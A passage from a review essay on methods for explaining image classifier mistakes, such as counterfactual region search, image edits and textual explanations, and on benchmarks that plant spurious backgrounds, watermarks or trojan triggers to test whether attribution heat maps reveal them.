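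A contrastive map shows which regions favoured the wrong species, but not whether the network would be right without them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, address this by searching for a small set of regions that makes the network favour the true species when everything else is black. For CUB photographs, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into 10 × 10 patches, rank them with an existing heat map, and group patches of similar rank into 25 regions of four patches each.
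2. Start with no regions selected. Try adding each region in turn and score the resulting set.
3. Keep the region that gives the highest score, then repeat with the remaining ones.
4. After each addition, record the probability of the true species. The set with the highest probability is the explanation.

The score is the sum of four parts. Let *F*(*S*) be the network's features when only the regions in *S* are visible, and *w* the last-layer weights of the true species. The two parts that refer to this species are

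consistency = cos(*F*(*S*), *w*) and collaboration = 1 − cos(*F*(everything except *S*), *w*),

where cos is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Consistency is high if the visible regions resemble the true species to the network. Collaboration is high if the rest of the picture no longer does. A third part, confidence, comes from a second network that estimates its own uncertainty, and the fourth, effectiveness, rewards regions that differ from one another.

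Chen and colleagues argue that the total is submodular, meaning a region adds less to a large set than to a small one. If so, the step-by-step search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total. But they assume in their proof that every added region helps, and in a misclassified photograph some regions lower the score of the true species.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) no longer make this claim for LiMA, the method's successor, which they present in another paper titled *Less is More*. They also revealed pictures region by region to ImageBind, a large multimodal model. Its response to the correct class dropped suddenly more often in 1,000 misclassified pictures than in 1,000 correctly classified ones.

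LiMA forms the regions from either 49 superpixels or the outlines drawn by Segment Anything, a network that divides pictures into objects and parts, so it no longer needs a heat map. It gives most weight to consistency and collaboration. It builds the ranking from both ends, placing a strong region near the front and a weak one near the back at each step. Ranking 49 regions this way takes 805 evaluations of the score, compared with 1,225 for the simple search.

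### Insertion, deletion and highest confidence

Researchers usually grade such rankings by hiding or revealing regions in order. For the deletion score, they start with the full picture, black out the highest-ranked regions first, and plot the class probability against the share of the picture removed. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. For the insertion score, they start with a black picture, reveal the highest-ranked regions first, and plot the probability against the share revealed, so a larger area is better.

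With *p*ᵢ the probability after step *i* and *t*ᵢ the share revealed or removed by then, both areas are

Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ₋₁ + *p*ᵢ)/2 · (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁).

Deletion is not very useful for explaining errors, because the true species starts with a low probability. Both papers therefore add the average highest confidence, which is the highest probability of the true species at any step up to a chosen limit, averaged over the pictures. Suppose this probability is 0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 when 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a picture is visible. The highest confidence is 0.6 and the insertion score is 0.36. The curve has to end at a low value because the network misclassifies the full picture.

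### Results on misclassified birds

Both papers used 400 misclassified CUB photographs per network, two for each species. The table shows the average highest confidence with no limit on how much of the picture is visible. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. HSIC-Attribution uses random masks, like RISE, and measures how strongly the output depends on each patch. The 2024 method formed its regions from HSIC-Attribution maps.

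| Network | Grad-CAM++ | HSIC-Attribution | RISE | 2024 method | LiMA, superpixels | LiMA, Segment Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.25 | – | 0.42 | – | – |
| ResNet-101 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On ResNet-101, the insertion score was 0.11 for Grad-CAM++, 0.14 for HSIC-Attribution, 0.18 for the 2024 method and 0.37 for LiMA with superpixels. LiMA's gains were much smaller on photographs that the network classified correctly. On those, it raised the insertion score from HSIC-Attribution's 0.68 to 0.77 and lowered the deletion score from 0.065 to 0.056.

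The 2024 comparison on errors did not include RISE, which turned out to be a stronger competitor. RISE exceeded the 2024 method's highest confidence on EfficientNetV2-M and had better insertion scores on all three networks where both have results.

The search methods also have a built-in advantage, because they look for sets of regions that resemble the true species and are then scored on the best set found along the way. When Chen and colleagues divided the pictures into 12 × 12 patches instead of 5 × 5, without using a heat map, the highest confidence rose from 0.45 to 0.55 but the insertion score fell from 0.17 to 0.12. More patches give the search more combinations to try, so part of the gain may do little to explain why the network was wrong.

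LiMA's figures with Segment Anything may be high simply because revealing an outline that contains the whole bird is much like blanking out the background. Blanking out the background also helped the classifiers that Aniraj and colleagues tested on Waterbirds.

### Evidence about the model, not causes

The 2024 paper calls the blacked-out regions the cause of the wrong prediction. The LiMA paper more carefully describes its regions as "model-level counterfactual evidence, not as formally identified causes". The search shows that the network favours the true species when it receives certain regions and black everywhere else, but not which of the hidden regions caused the error.

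For example, suppose a network confuses two look-alike species and the background favours neither.

| Part of the picture | Species A (true) | Species B (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Rest of the bird | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Background | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Logit** | **3.9** | **4.1** |

Revealing only the bird's head changes the prediction from B to A. The bird's body caused the error, but a viewer might well blame the background because it takes up much more of the hidden area. Restoring the body and the background separately would show the cause, since the prediction returns to B when the body reappears but not when the background does.

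Another useful check would be to run the same search for an unrelated species. If a few patches of a gull photograph can also produce a confident prediction of puffin, finding patches that support the true species is weak evidence. The black filling may also contribute to such results. The search needs the true label, and if the label given is wrong, the method will still look for regions that support it.

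### Exchanging regions between two birds

Counterfactual visual explanations replace parts of the picture instead of hiding them. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start with a query photograph that the network assigns to one species and a second photograph, the distractor, that it assigns to another. They exchange cells in the grid of features that the network computes from each picture:

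new features = (1 − *a*) · query features + *a* · rearranged distractor features.

*a* is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 for the others. The aim is to change the label with as few replacements as possible. A 7 × 7 grid allows 49 × 49, or 2,401, single replacements. The method tries them all, keeps the one that most raises the probability of the distractor's species, and repeats until the label changes. In one example, replacing the beak region makes the network more likely to classify a crested auklet as a red-faced cormorant. To explain an error, a user could take the misclassified photograph as the query and a correctly classified photograph of the true species as the distractor.

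*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) adds a preference for exchanging matching body parts, such as a wing for a wing, and chooses cells from several distractor photographs. On CUB with a VGG-16 network, its method needed 3.9 exchanges on average, compared with 5.5 for the method of Goyal and colleagues. The replaced cells lay on the bird 99.1% of the time, up from 94.2%, and the exchanged cells showed the same body part 35.3% of the time, up from 8.3%.

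Goyal and colleagues consider an explanation better when more of its cells fall on the bird. *SCOUT* (2020), which describes a related method, criticises theirs for sometimes highlighting irrelevant cues such as the background. This standard makes sense for teaching people to tell birds apart, a use Goyal and colleagues tested with some success, but it is a poor one for finding causal confusion. If the network relies on the sea, an explanation that highlights the sea is correct, and a preference for matching body parts could hide that reliance.

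As with Grad-CAM, selecting cells on the bird doesn't rule out that the classifier used the background. According to Vandenhende and colleagues, each cell of the VGG-16 grid responds to an area 212 pixels wide in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. For their ResNet-50, the area is 299 pixels wide. Copying a beak cell into another picture may therefore also copy some information about the sea. Using an earlier layer of the ResNet-50, which localises better, reduced the number of exchanges from 8.0 to 3.2.

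### Editing the picture until the label changes

Other methods use an image generator to edit the photograph. Many use diffusion models, which create pictures by removing noise in small steps. These methods add noise to the photograph, then remove it while the classifier's gradients steer each step towards the target species. *FiRe* (2026) describes weaknesses of this approach, including unstable gradients and edits that spread beyond the relevant region. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of generator that transforms the picture directly towards the chosen class with less computation. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets the user switch named concepts on or off.

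An edited picture can reveal more than a heat map, because it shows what changed as well as where. But the generator that edits the picture also learns which things occur together. If its training pictures usually show gulls by the sea, an edit meant to produce a gull may add both a gull's bill and some water, even if the water has no effect on the classifier's label. The user would have to apply the two changes separately to find out which one changed the label.

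Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, try to prevent changes to spurious features. They train an extra network to split the classifier's features into causal and spurious factors, then look for an edited picture *x*′ that minimises

error for the target label + *α* · change in the spurious factors.

On photographs of faces, Qiao and colleagues' edits changed the classifier's output for "smile" in 97.85% of cases, compared with 77.5% for an earlier method, ACE. Their edits also avoided the dark patches that ACE had put on some women's chins to make them look older. The researchers attribute these patches to a correlation between age and beards among the men in the data.

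Those patches could be the most interesting result for someone looking for causal confusion, since they suggest that the age classifier relies on beards. Qiao and colleagues accept that a classifier may rely on spurious factors, but they consider changes to these factors uninformative. Their method is therefore better suited to showing what should change the label than to finding why the network was wrong.

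In an experiment more useful for this purpose, they increased *α* and found that fewer edits changed the label. They conclude that spurious shortcuts had driven many of the earlier changes. That may be right, but any tighter restriction makes the label harder to change. A fairer test would compare this result with the result of an equally strong penalty on other features. Their method also assumes that causal and spurious factors are independent, which is doubtful for birds and their habitats.

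### The jay and the heron

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) presents FaithTrace, a method that explains predictions with short phrases. In one example, a network classified a jay as a little blue heron, and FaithTrace produced the explanation "wetland habitat". Two older methods produced "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which could describe almost any bird.

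FaithTrace starts with 130 candidate phrases. A language model writes 100 of them from the predicted label alone, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the label and the photograph. The method translates the classifier's features into those of CLIP so that it can compare them with text. For each phrase, it finds the direction *v* in which the classifier's features would have to move to match the phrase better. The phrase's score is

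∂*f*_heron/∂*h* · *v*,

the rate at which the heron logit rises in that direction. "Wetland habitat" scored 0.059, while the two other phrases scored about −0.01.

Yamauchi and colleagues note that most of the little blue herons in the training data stand in wetlands, and conclude that a spurious background correlation drove the prediction. This is plausible, but the score doesn't establish it. A language model asked to describe little blue herons is likely to mention wetlands whatever the photograph shows. The direction for "wetland habitat" may also represent the long legs and bills of birds that live there, because CLIP learned from captioned pictures in which the birds and the habitat appear together.

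Another problem is that the score measures what would raise the heron logit rather than what did raise it in this photograph. If the classifier's last layer is linear, as in a standard ResNet, the gradient of the heron logit is the same for every picture. The photograph then affects a phrase's score only by changing the direction *v*, so "wetland habitat" might score well even for a photograph of a jay in a garden.

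The paper also moves the features by larger amounts and measures the network's confidence in "heron" relative to its strongest rival. Over six steps, moving away from "wetland habitat" lowered this confidence by a total of 1.03, but moving away from "bird in motion" lowered it by 0.77, so much of the drop seems to come from disturbing the features at all. Moving towards the phrases separated them better, raising confidence by 0.37 for "wetland habitat" and 0.03 for "bird in motion". FaithTrace also outscored the older methods on 100 misclassified pictures per network, which is unsurprising because it selects phrases by nearly the same measure used to score them.

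None of these tests changes the photograph, so confirming the explanation would require replacing the wetland background. If the explanation is right, the network should then favour "jay" by a clear margin. It should also misclassify other jays as herons more often when they are pasted into wetlands than when the same jays are pasted into gardens or woods. Running FaithTrace on correctly classified jays far from water would also help show whether "wetland habitat" scores just as well for the heron logit there.

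The main alternative is that the network confused the birds themselves, perhaps because many jays are blue and so is the heron. In that case, recolouring the jay's feathers would do more to correct the prediction than removing the wetland.

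## Tests in which the spurious feature is known in advance

Nobody knows for certain what the network relied on when it labelled the jay a heron, so nobody can say whether "wetland habitat" was the right explanation. The same problem affects heat maps of ordinary photographs. To grade a map, researchers need a ground-truth mask marking the pixels that hold the feature the network relies on, and they usually don't have one for a network trained on ordinary photographs.

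An outline of the bird cannot replace advance knowledge of the spurious feature because, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out, a network may also use background cues. Researchers still use object outlines to grade heatmaps, however. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, report that their method improves localisation (how well the heat matches the object's region) by about 24%. If a network relies on the sea, a less accurate map could score better on this measure.

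*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the network's output. Only the features that influence the output can serve as ground truth for a heat map. Experimenters therefore often plant a spurious feature in the training pictures, confirm that the network uses it, and check whether the maps highlight it.

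### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built a test of this kind from about 5,000 pictures of birds from CUB and about 5,000 of dogs from another dataset. They placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate both on pictures with the animals and on pictures of only sky or bamboo, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

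They then applied 15 attribution methods to 190 pictures and compared the maps with two masks. The strict mask is fully bright at every background pixel and black on the animal. To make the lenient mask, they ran the same attribution method on the background alone and used the result to weight the strict mask.

They measured the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. For two small windows at the same position, it is

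SSIM = (2*μ*₁*μ*₂ + *c*)(2*σ*₁₂ + *d*) / ((*μ*₁² + *μ*₂² + *c*)(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + *d*)),

where *μ* is a window's average brightness, *σ*² is its variance, *σ*₁₂ is the covariance between the two windows, and *c* and *d* are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for a whole picture is the average over all windows. Identical pictures score 1.

| Method | Lenient mask | Strict mask |
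|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.075 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.89 | 0.063 |

All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the lenient mask. On the strict mask, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two close to zero. Maps of random noise scored about 0.000003. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can diagnose a spurious background.

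### What the two masks measure

VarGrad did best on the lenient mask and second worst on the strict one. It works like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image instead of their average. Both VarGrad and SmoothGrad squared involve squaring, which makes weak scores much weaker relative to the strongest, so their maps are probably almost black apart from a few bright spots.

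A nearly black map would explain both of VarGrad's scores. If the map had a uniform brightness of 0.03 in some window of sky, where the strict mask has a brightness of 1, the SSIM with the usual constants would be about 0.06. The lenient mask is about as dark as the map, because it comes from the same method, so the SSIM would be close to 1.

A method can therefore score low on the strict mask even if it detected the background's influence. If the network recognises bamboo by a few stems, a correct map should leave the rest of the forest dark. An uninformative map can also score high, since a uniform mid-grey one would score 0.80 in every window of pure background. A high score on the lenient mask shows mainly that adding the animal hardly changed the map elsewhere.

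SSIM can also be high for maps that rank pixels very differently. In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues computed gradient maps for pictures of clothes from two networks, one trained on clothes and the other on handwritten digits. The SSIM between the maps was 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only about 0.001. In a third experiment, they compared maps of the same training pictures from a network that had learned the correct labels and one that had learned wrong labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, which they took as a sign that the maps might not help find labelling errors.

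A more convincing test would be to train one network on the planted backgrounds and another on varied backgrounds, then compare their explanation maps for the same pictures, as Clark and colleagues did with their watermark.

### Would a person reject the faulty model?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. This study used a different network, trained to recognise ten dog breeds. The researchers made a faulty version by giving each breed its own background in the training images, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a highway for pugs. Participants saw pictures of four breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready for sale.

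| Median rating (mean in brackets) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Model trained on planted backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the faulty model lower. With integrated gradients, the two models had the same median rating, and the faulty model's mean was slightly higher. For all three methods, most participants said that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended the model.

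Participants were much surer about a network trained on random labels, which got median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, than about the one trained on planted backgrounds. The random-label network's predictions were visibly wrong, and participants mostly cited them as their reason for rejecting it. The planted-background network was harder to judge because its test pictures had the same backgrounds as its training pictures, so its predictions would mostly have been right.

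The pictures themselves may have helped participants, since a row of pugs on highways looks odd even without a heat map. Ratings of the same pictures without maps would have shown how much the maps contributed.

### Forcing the network to use the planted feature

The strict mask assumes that the network uses only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, the animals alone, and both together. The 97% shows that the background was enough for a correct answer, but not that the network ignored the animal, so some heat on the bird could be correct. A background with a dog-shaped hole also shows that the missing animal is a dog, so a map that highlights everything except the dog might mean that the network uses its outline.

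Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by making the original photographs useless for predicting the label. They chose pairs of easily confused species, such as common tern and Forster's tern, and collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. In the main experiment, they reassigned the two labels at random and then altered only the photographs that had one of the two labels. The five alterations were a watermark, a stripe of noise, a stripe with shifted colours, a darkened centre and blurred edges. A network that did not use the alteration would have an expected accuracy of only 50%.

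They trained 100 networks, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they calculated the share of the total attribution that fell inside the altered region *F*:

share = (sum of |*s*ᵢ| over pixels in *F*) / (sum of |*s*ᵢ| over all pixels),

where *s*ᵢ is the score of pixel *i*. They expected a share close to 100%. None of the five methods they tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached this consistently. SHAP did best with 69%, but the altered regions covered 40% of the picture on average, so an evenly spread map would have scored 40%.

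The expected 100% is too strict for some alterations. To tell whether the centre of a photograph has been darkened, a network can compare it with the edges. The edges alone don't predict the label, but they help the network interpret the centre, like the grey rock in the earlier suppressor example. Some heat outside the altered region could therefore be correct for darkening, and perhaps for colour shifts and blur. This doesn't apply to the watermark, which is recognisable without the rest of the picture.

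The maps often showed a watermark's presence better than its absence. When only one species has a watermark, an empty corner is evidence for the other species, but a method that hides parts of the picture can't easily show this because the corner contains nothing to hide. Similarly, a network might predict "landbird" because it finds no water, and the heat map might not show this.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how well the original photographs predicted the label. If a share *r* of the photographs keep their true labels, a network that uses only the bird can reach an accuracy of at most *r*. They calculated that when Shapley values divide the credit for a perfect network's accuracy between the bird and the alteration, the alteration should get at least 1.5 − *r*, or at least 80% when *r* = 0.7. SHAP's scores for the watermark clearly fell as *r* rose, as expected, but even SHAP showed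 no such trend for the other alterations.

### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), planted features known as trojans. A trojan makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears in the picture. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, some of which contained a trigger and a false label. There were 12 triggers of three types:

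- four patches pasted into the picture, such as a smiley that changes any prediction to "bullfrog"
- four styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of jellybeans
- four objects that appear naturally in photographs, such as a fork that changes the prediction to "cicada"

The patches changed the prediction as intended in 92% to 98% of test pictures, the styles in 82% to 100%, and the natural objects in only 31% to 43%.

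They tested 16 attribution methods from Captum, a software library, using only the patch triggers. For 100 pictures containing a patch, they calculated the correlation between each heat map and a mask with 1 for every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat a simple edge detector. The gradient, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two other methods that perturb the input did modestly better than it on average. The rest, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, did not.

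The results also depend on the choice of measure. An earlier version of the comparison used the average absolute difference per pixel between map and mask. By that measure, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map. A blank map is wrong only on the patch, which covers 8% of the picture, so its average error is just 0.08. A map that marks the patch perfectly but gives every other pixel a score of 0.1 has an average error of 0.09, even though it would show a viewer exactly where the patch is. Correlation is a fairer measure because this map would get a perfect score of 1.

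A heat map can reveal a trigger only if someone already has a picture containing it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine feature synthesis tools, which generate or search for images that push the network towards a chosen label. They showed these images to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People were right 47% of the time with the best single tool and 49% with all nine together. None of the tools worked well for the style triggers.

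### Do the maps follow the network's reliance?

Another approach is to vary how much a network relies on the planted feature and check whether the maps change accordingly. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, developed such a test because they distrusted deletion tests. In a network that detects unsafe computer code, deleting the input words that the gradient or integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the network's score by about 72%, whereas deleting words at random lowered it by 88%.

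In one of their tests, they train a network to respond to a trigger and save copies during training. For each copy, they record the probability of the trigger's label and how much of the trigger the brightest 10% of the attribution map covers. In their ResNet-18 example, the two measures had a correlation of 0.979 for the gradient and 0.607 for LIME. In a similar test, Zhou and colleagues tracked the attribution share as accuracy rose during training and found a clear increase only for SHAP with the watermark. The results may differ because several of Zhou and colleagues' alterations, such as blurred edges, were large and diffuse.

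A map can be hard to read even when the correlation is high. If the coverage of the trigger rose from 2% to 10% in step with the network's reliance, the correlation would be nearly perfect, but most of the heat could still be outside the trigger.

Newer tests vary how often the planted feature occurs in training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a growing share of the small photographs in one class. As the share grew, more of the brightest pixels in the paper's maps fell inside the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tested methods that score named concepts instead of pixels, using a planted shortcut at 11 rates from 0% to 100%. As a network relied more on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean pictures fell, so the scores of the real concepts should have fallen too. On photographs of faces, one method's scores instead tended to rise as clean accuracy fell,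 with a correlation of −0.84.

### Synthetic birds

Planting a feature shows that a network uses it, but usually not how much the network uses everything else. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures this with computer-generated birds. Its dataset, modelled on CUB, has 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can redraw a bird without one part, such as its beak, and leave everything else unchanged. The true importance of the beak is the drop in the logit when it is removed. The training pictures also include birds with missing parts, so a beakless bird falls within the training distribution.

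Hesse and colleagues sum the heatmap values over each part of the bird and check whether the totals correlate with the parts' measured importances. They also remove background objects one at a time and count how many removals lower the logit by less than 5%. This second test evaluates the network rather than the heatmap, and would reveal a network that depends on the background.

Like occlusion, removing one part at a time can miss parts that are each enough to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their importance scores assume the network processes each part individually, which real networks may not do. How a part is removed may also matter, so *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) checks rankings of FunnyBirds parts against two removal methods, filling the gap from its surroundings and replacing the part with background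 texture.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduced these birds to white silhouettes on black and tested six attribution methods on a ResNet-50. The table shows five of the methods. The overlap score is the share of importance that the map and the ground truth place on the same pixels, with a maximum of 1. The separation score measures how well the map ranks important pixels above randomly chosen ones, and a random map would score 0.5.

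| Method | Overlap | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 |

LIME did best on separation and worst on overlap. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the superpixels in LIME and KernelSHAP separate the bird from the background, but both methods distribute importance wrongly among the bird's parts. Separation seems more relevant for detecting reliance on the background, but a white bird on black is a very easy case for superpixels. The differences in overlap mean little, because the scores varied widely from picture to picture.

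Some benchmarks take the ground truth from the data instead of from the network's behaviour. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and uses the shape as the ground-truth mask. The scenes don't predict the label, so a good network should rely on the shape, but it might use only a corner of a square. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that such ground truth is trustworthy only when researchers also build the model by hand, because trained models can solve the same task in different ways. The correct map is known for a handmade model, but that model may behave quite differently from a network trained on photographs.

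### Are planted features too crude?

Planted features such as smileys and watermarks are much cruder than natural ones such as a bird's habitat. Natural spurious features vary from photograph to photograph, overlap with legitimate evidence and predict the label imperfectly. A method that highlights a planted patch might therefore still miss a classifier's slight reliance on reeds. Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP detected conspicuous watermarks better than faint ones, but people need heat maps most for features they would otherwise overlook.

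Casper and colleagues note that planting a trigger tends to create a strong association, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real fault. The usual reply is that failure on an easy case is still informative. If a method can't locate a patch that nearly always changes the label, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler cue such as reeds.

I find this reply convincing only when the planted feature is easier in every respect that matters.

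A patch is more conspicuous than a habitat but much smaller, and a coarse map might show a whole lake more clearly than a smiley. Casper and colleagues point out that occlusion, the most successful method on the patches, has trouble with large features and sets of features. Its success might therefore not carry over to backgrounds. Some failures may also come from the grading, as with the nearly black maps and the strict mask. Casper and colleagues leave open how strongly a failure on their benchmark counts against a method.

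Greater realism doesn't always change the results. Hesse and colleagues also tried real background images and textured body parts, and found their analysis largely unaffected because the networks learned to ignore these additions. That is reassuring about visual detail, but not about spurious backgrounds, which networks learn to use.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it to interpret a real model. Developers first train a network that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then check whether the method highlights that feature. For a bird classifier, they could randomise the labels of two species, put one label's photographs on lakes and the other's on meadows, and check whether the heatmaps highlight the background. A second network, trained with the same backgrounds assigned at random, would show how much the heatmaps highlight the background even when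 it doesn't help predict the label.

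## Tests in which the user does not know what to look for

Someone who checks a new classifier usually doesn't know which spurious feature it relies on, if any. In a planted-feature test, the experimenters choose the feature, pick images that contain it and know which part of each image the heatmap should highlight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user lacks that knowledge. In their example, an engineer receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the images, which the engineer doesn't know about.

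### The tag, the stripe and the blur

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks for three tasks: estimating an age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and naming dog breeds. To make a faulty network, they added one of three features to the training pictures of a single class:

- a tag with the hospital's initials, "MGH"
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a slight blur over the background

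In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on pictures from the pre-puberty group. To confirm that a network relied on the feature, they calculated its spurious score. For a feature planted in class *j*, this is

spurious score = *P*(prediction with the feature = *j* | prediction without it ≠ *j*).

Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the features, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every feature and class. Like accuracy after a background swap, the score counts only changed labels, so a "sound" network may still rely a little on the tag. A network that relies partly on habitat would probably fall between the two thresholds, where the study has no data.

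They then compared heat maps using SSIM, the measure of picture similarity from their 2020 study, in three ways:

- **Known-signal detection** compares the faulty network's map of a picture containing the feature with the ground-truth mask. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the faulty and sound networks' maps of a picture without the feature. A high score is bad, because someone who has only ordinary pictures gets no warning.
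- **False alarm** compares the two networks' maps of a picture with the feature. A high score is bad here too, because the sound network then looks faulty. A variant compares the sound network's map with the mask.

The table gives the results for dog breeds and the tag.

| Method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | Sound network's map against the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
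| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps can confirm that a classifier relies on a visible feature the user already suspects, but can't reliably reveal an unknown one. Even to confirm a suspicion, the user needs an image that contains the feature and a heat map for the class associated with that feature.

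### Reading the scores

By the paper's rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, and above 0.75 means high similarity. Most of the cause-for-concern scores are around 0.4, so the faulty and sound networks produced fairly different maps even for untagged pictures. The engineer can't see this difference, because they have only one network and don't know what a sound one's map would look like. Two sound networks would also produce somewhat different maps, because training starts from random weights. The scores would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between two sound networks' maps.

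The last column is more worrying, because the sound networks' maps matched the tag's mask about as well as the faulty networks' maps did. With the gradient, they matched it better (0.76 for the sound networks, 0.71 for the faulty ones). The gap was wider on the hand X-rays but in the other direction, with integrated gradients scoring 0.67 for the faulty network and 0.46 for the sound one. Adebayo and colleagues take the generally similar scores as a sign that heat maps tend to mark the tag whether or not the network relies on it.

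Another possible reason for these scores is that the mask of a small tag is almost entirely black, so mostly dark maps match it well, as they matched the lenient mask in the 2020 study. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem in their watermark experiment by measuring the heat inside the watermark's area, and their results support the same conclusion about false alarms.

For the blur, known-signal detection was only 0.13 to 0.35, depending on the task and method. Some of this drop may again come from the mask, which is mostly bright because the blurred background fills much of the picture. The figures are also uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

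### Concepts and training pictures

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce heat maps. The first, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names. The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's features for these pictures from those for other pictures. The classifier's weights give a direction that represents the concept. As in FaithTrace, the method then calculates how fast the class's logit rises in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this rate is positive.

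TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. But when the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. A user who doesn't think to test for a hospital tag would therefore get no hint of it from the score for "wrist".

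Training-point ranking lists the training pictures that most affected a given prediction. It estimates how much the error on a test picture *x* would change if a training picture *z* counted for slightly more in training:

influence = −∇ℓ(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error with respect to the network's weights and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. For a tagged test picture, tagged training pictures rose to the top of a faulty network's list. A user who noticed this could identify the tag, but would need to start from a tagged picture. One common quality check was misleading. It counts how many of the top-ranked pictures belong to the same class as the test picture, and this share went up in the faulty networks, because all the tagged pictures came from one class.

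### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

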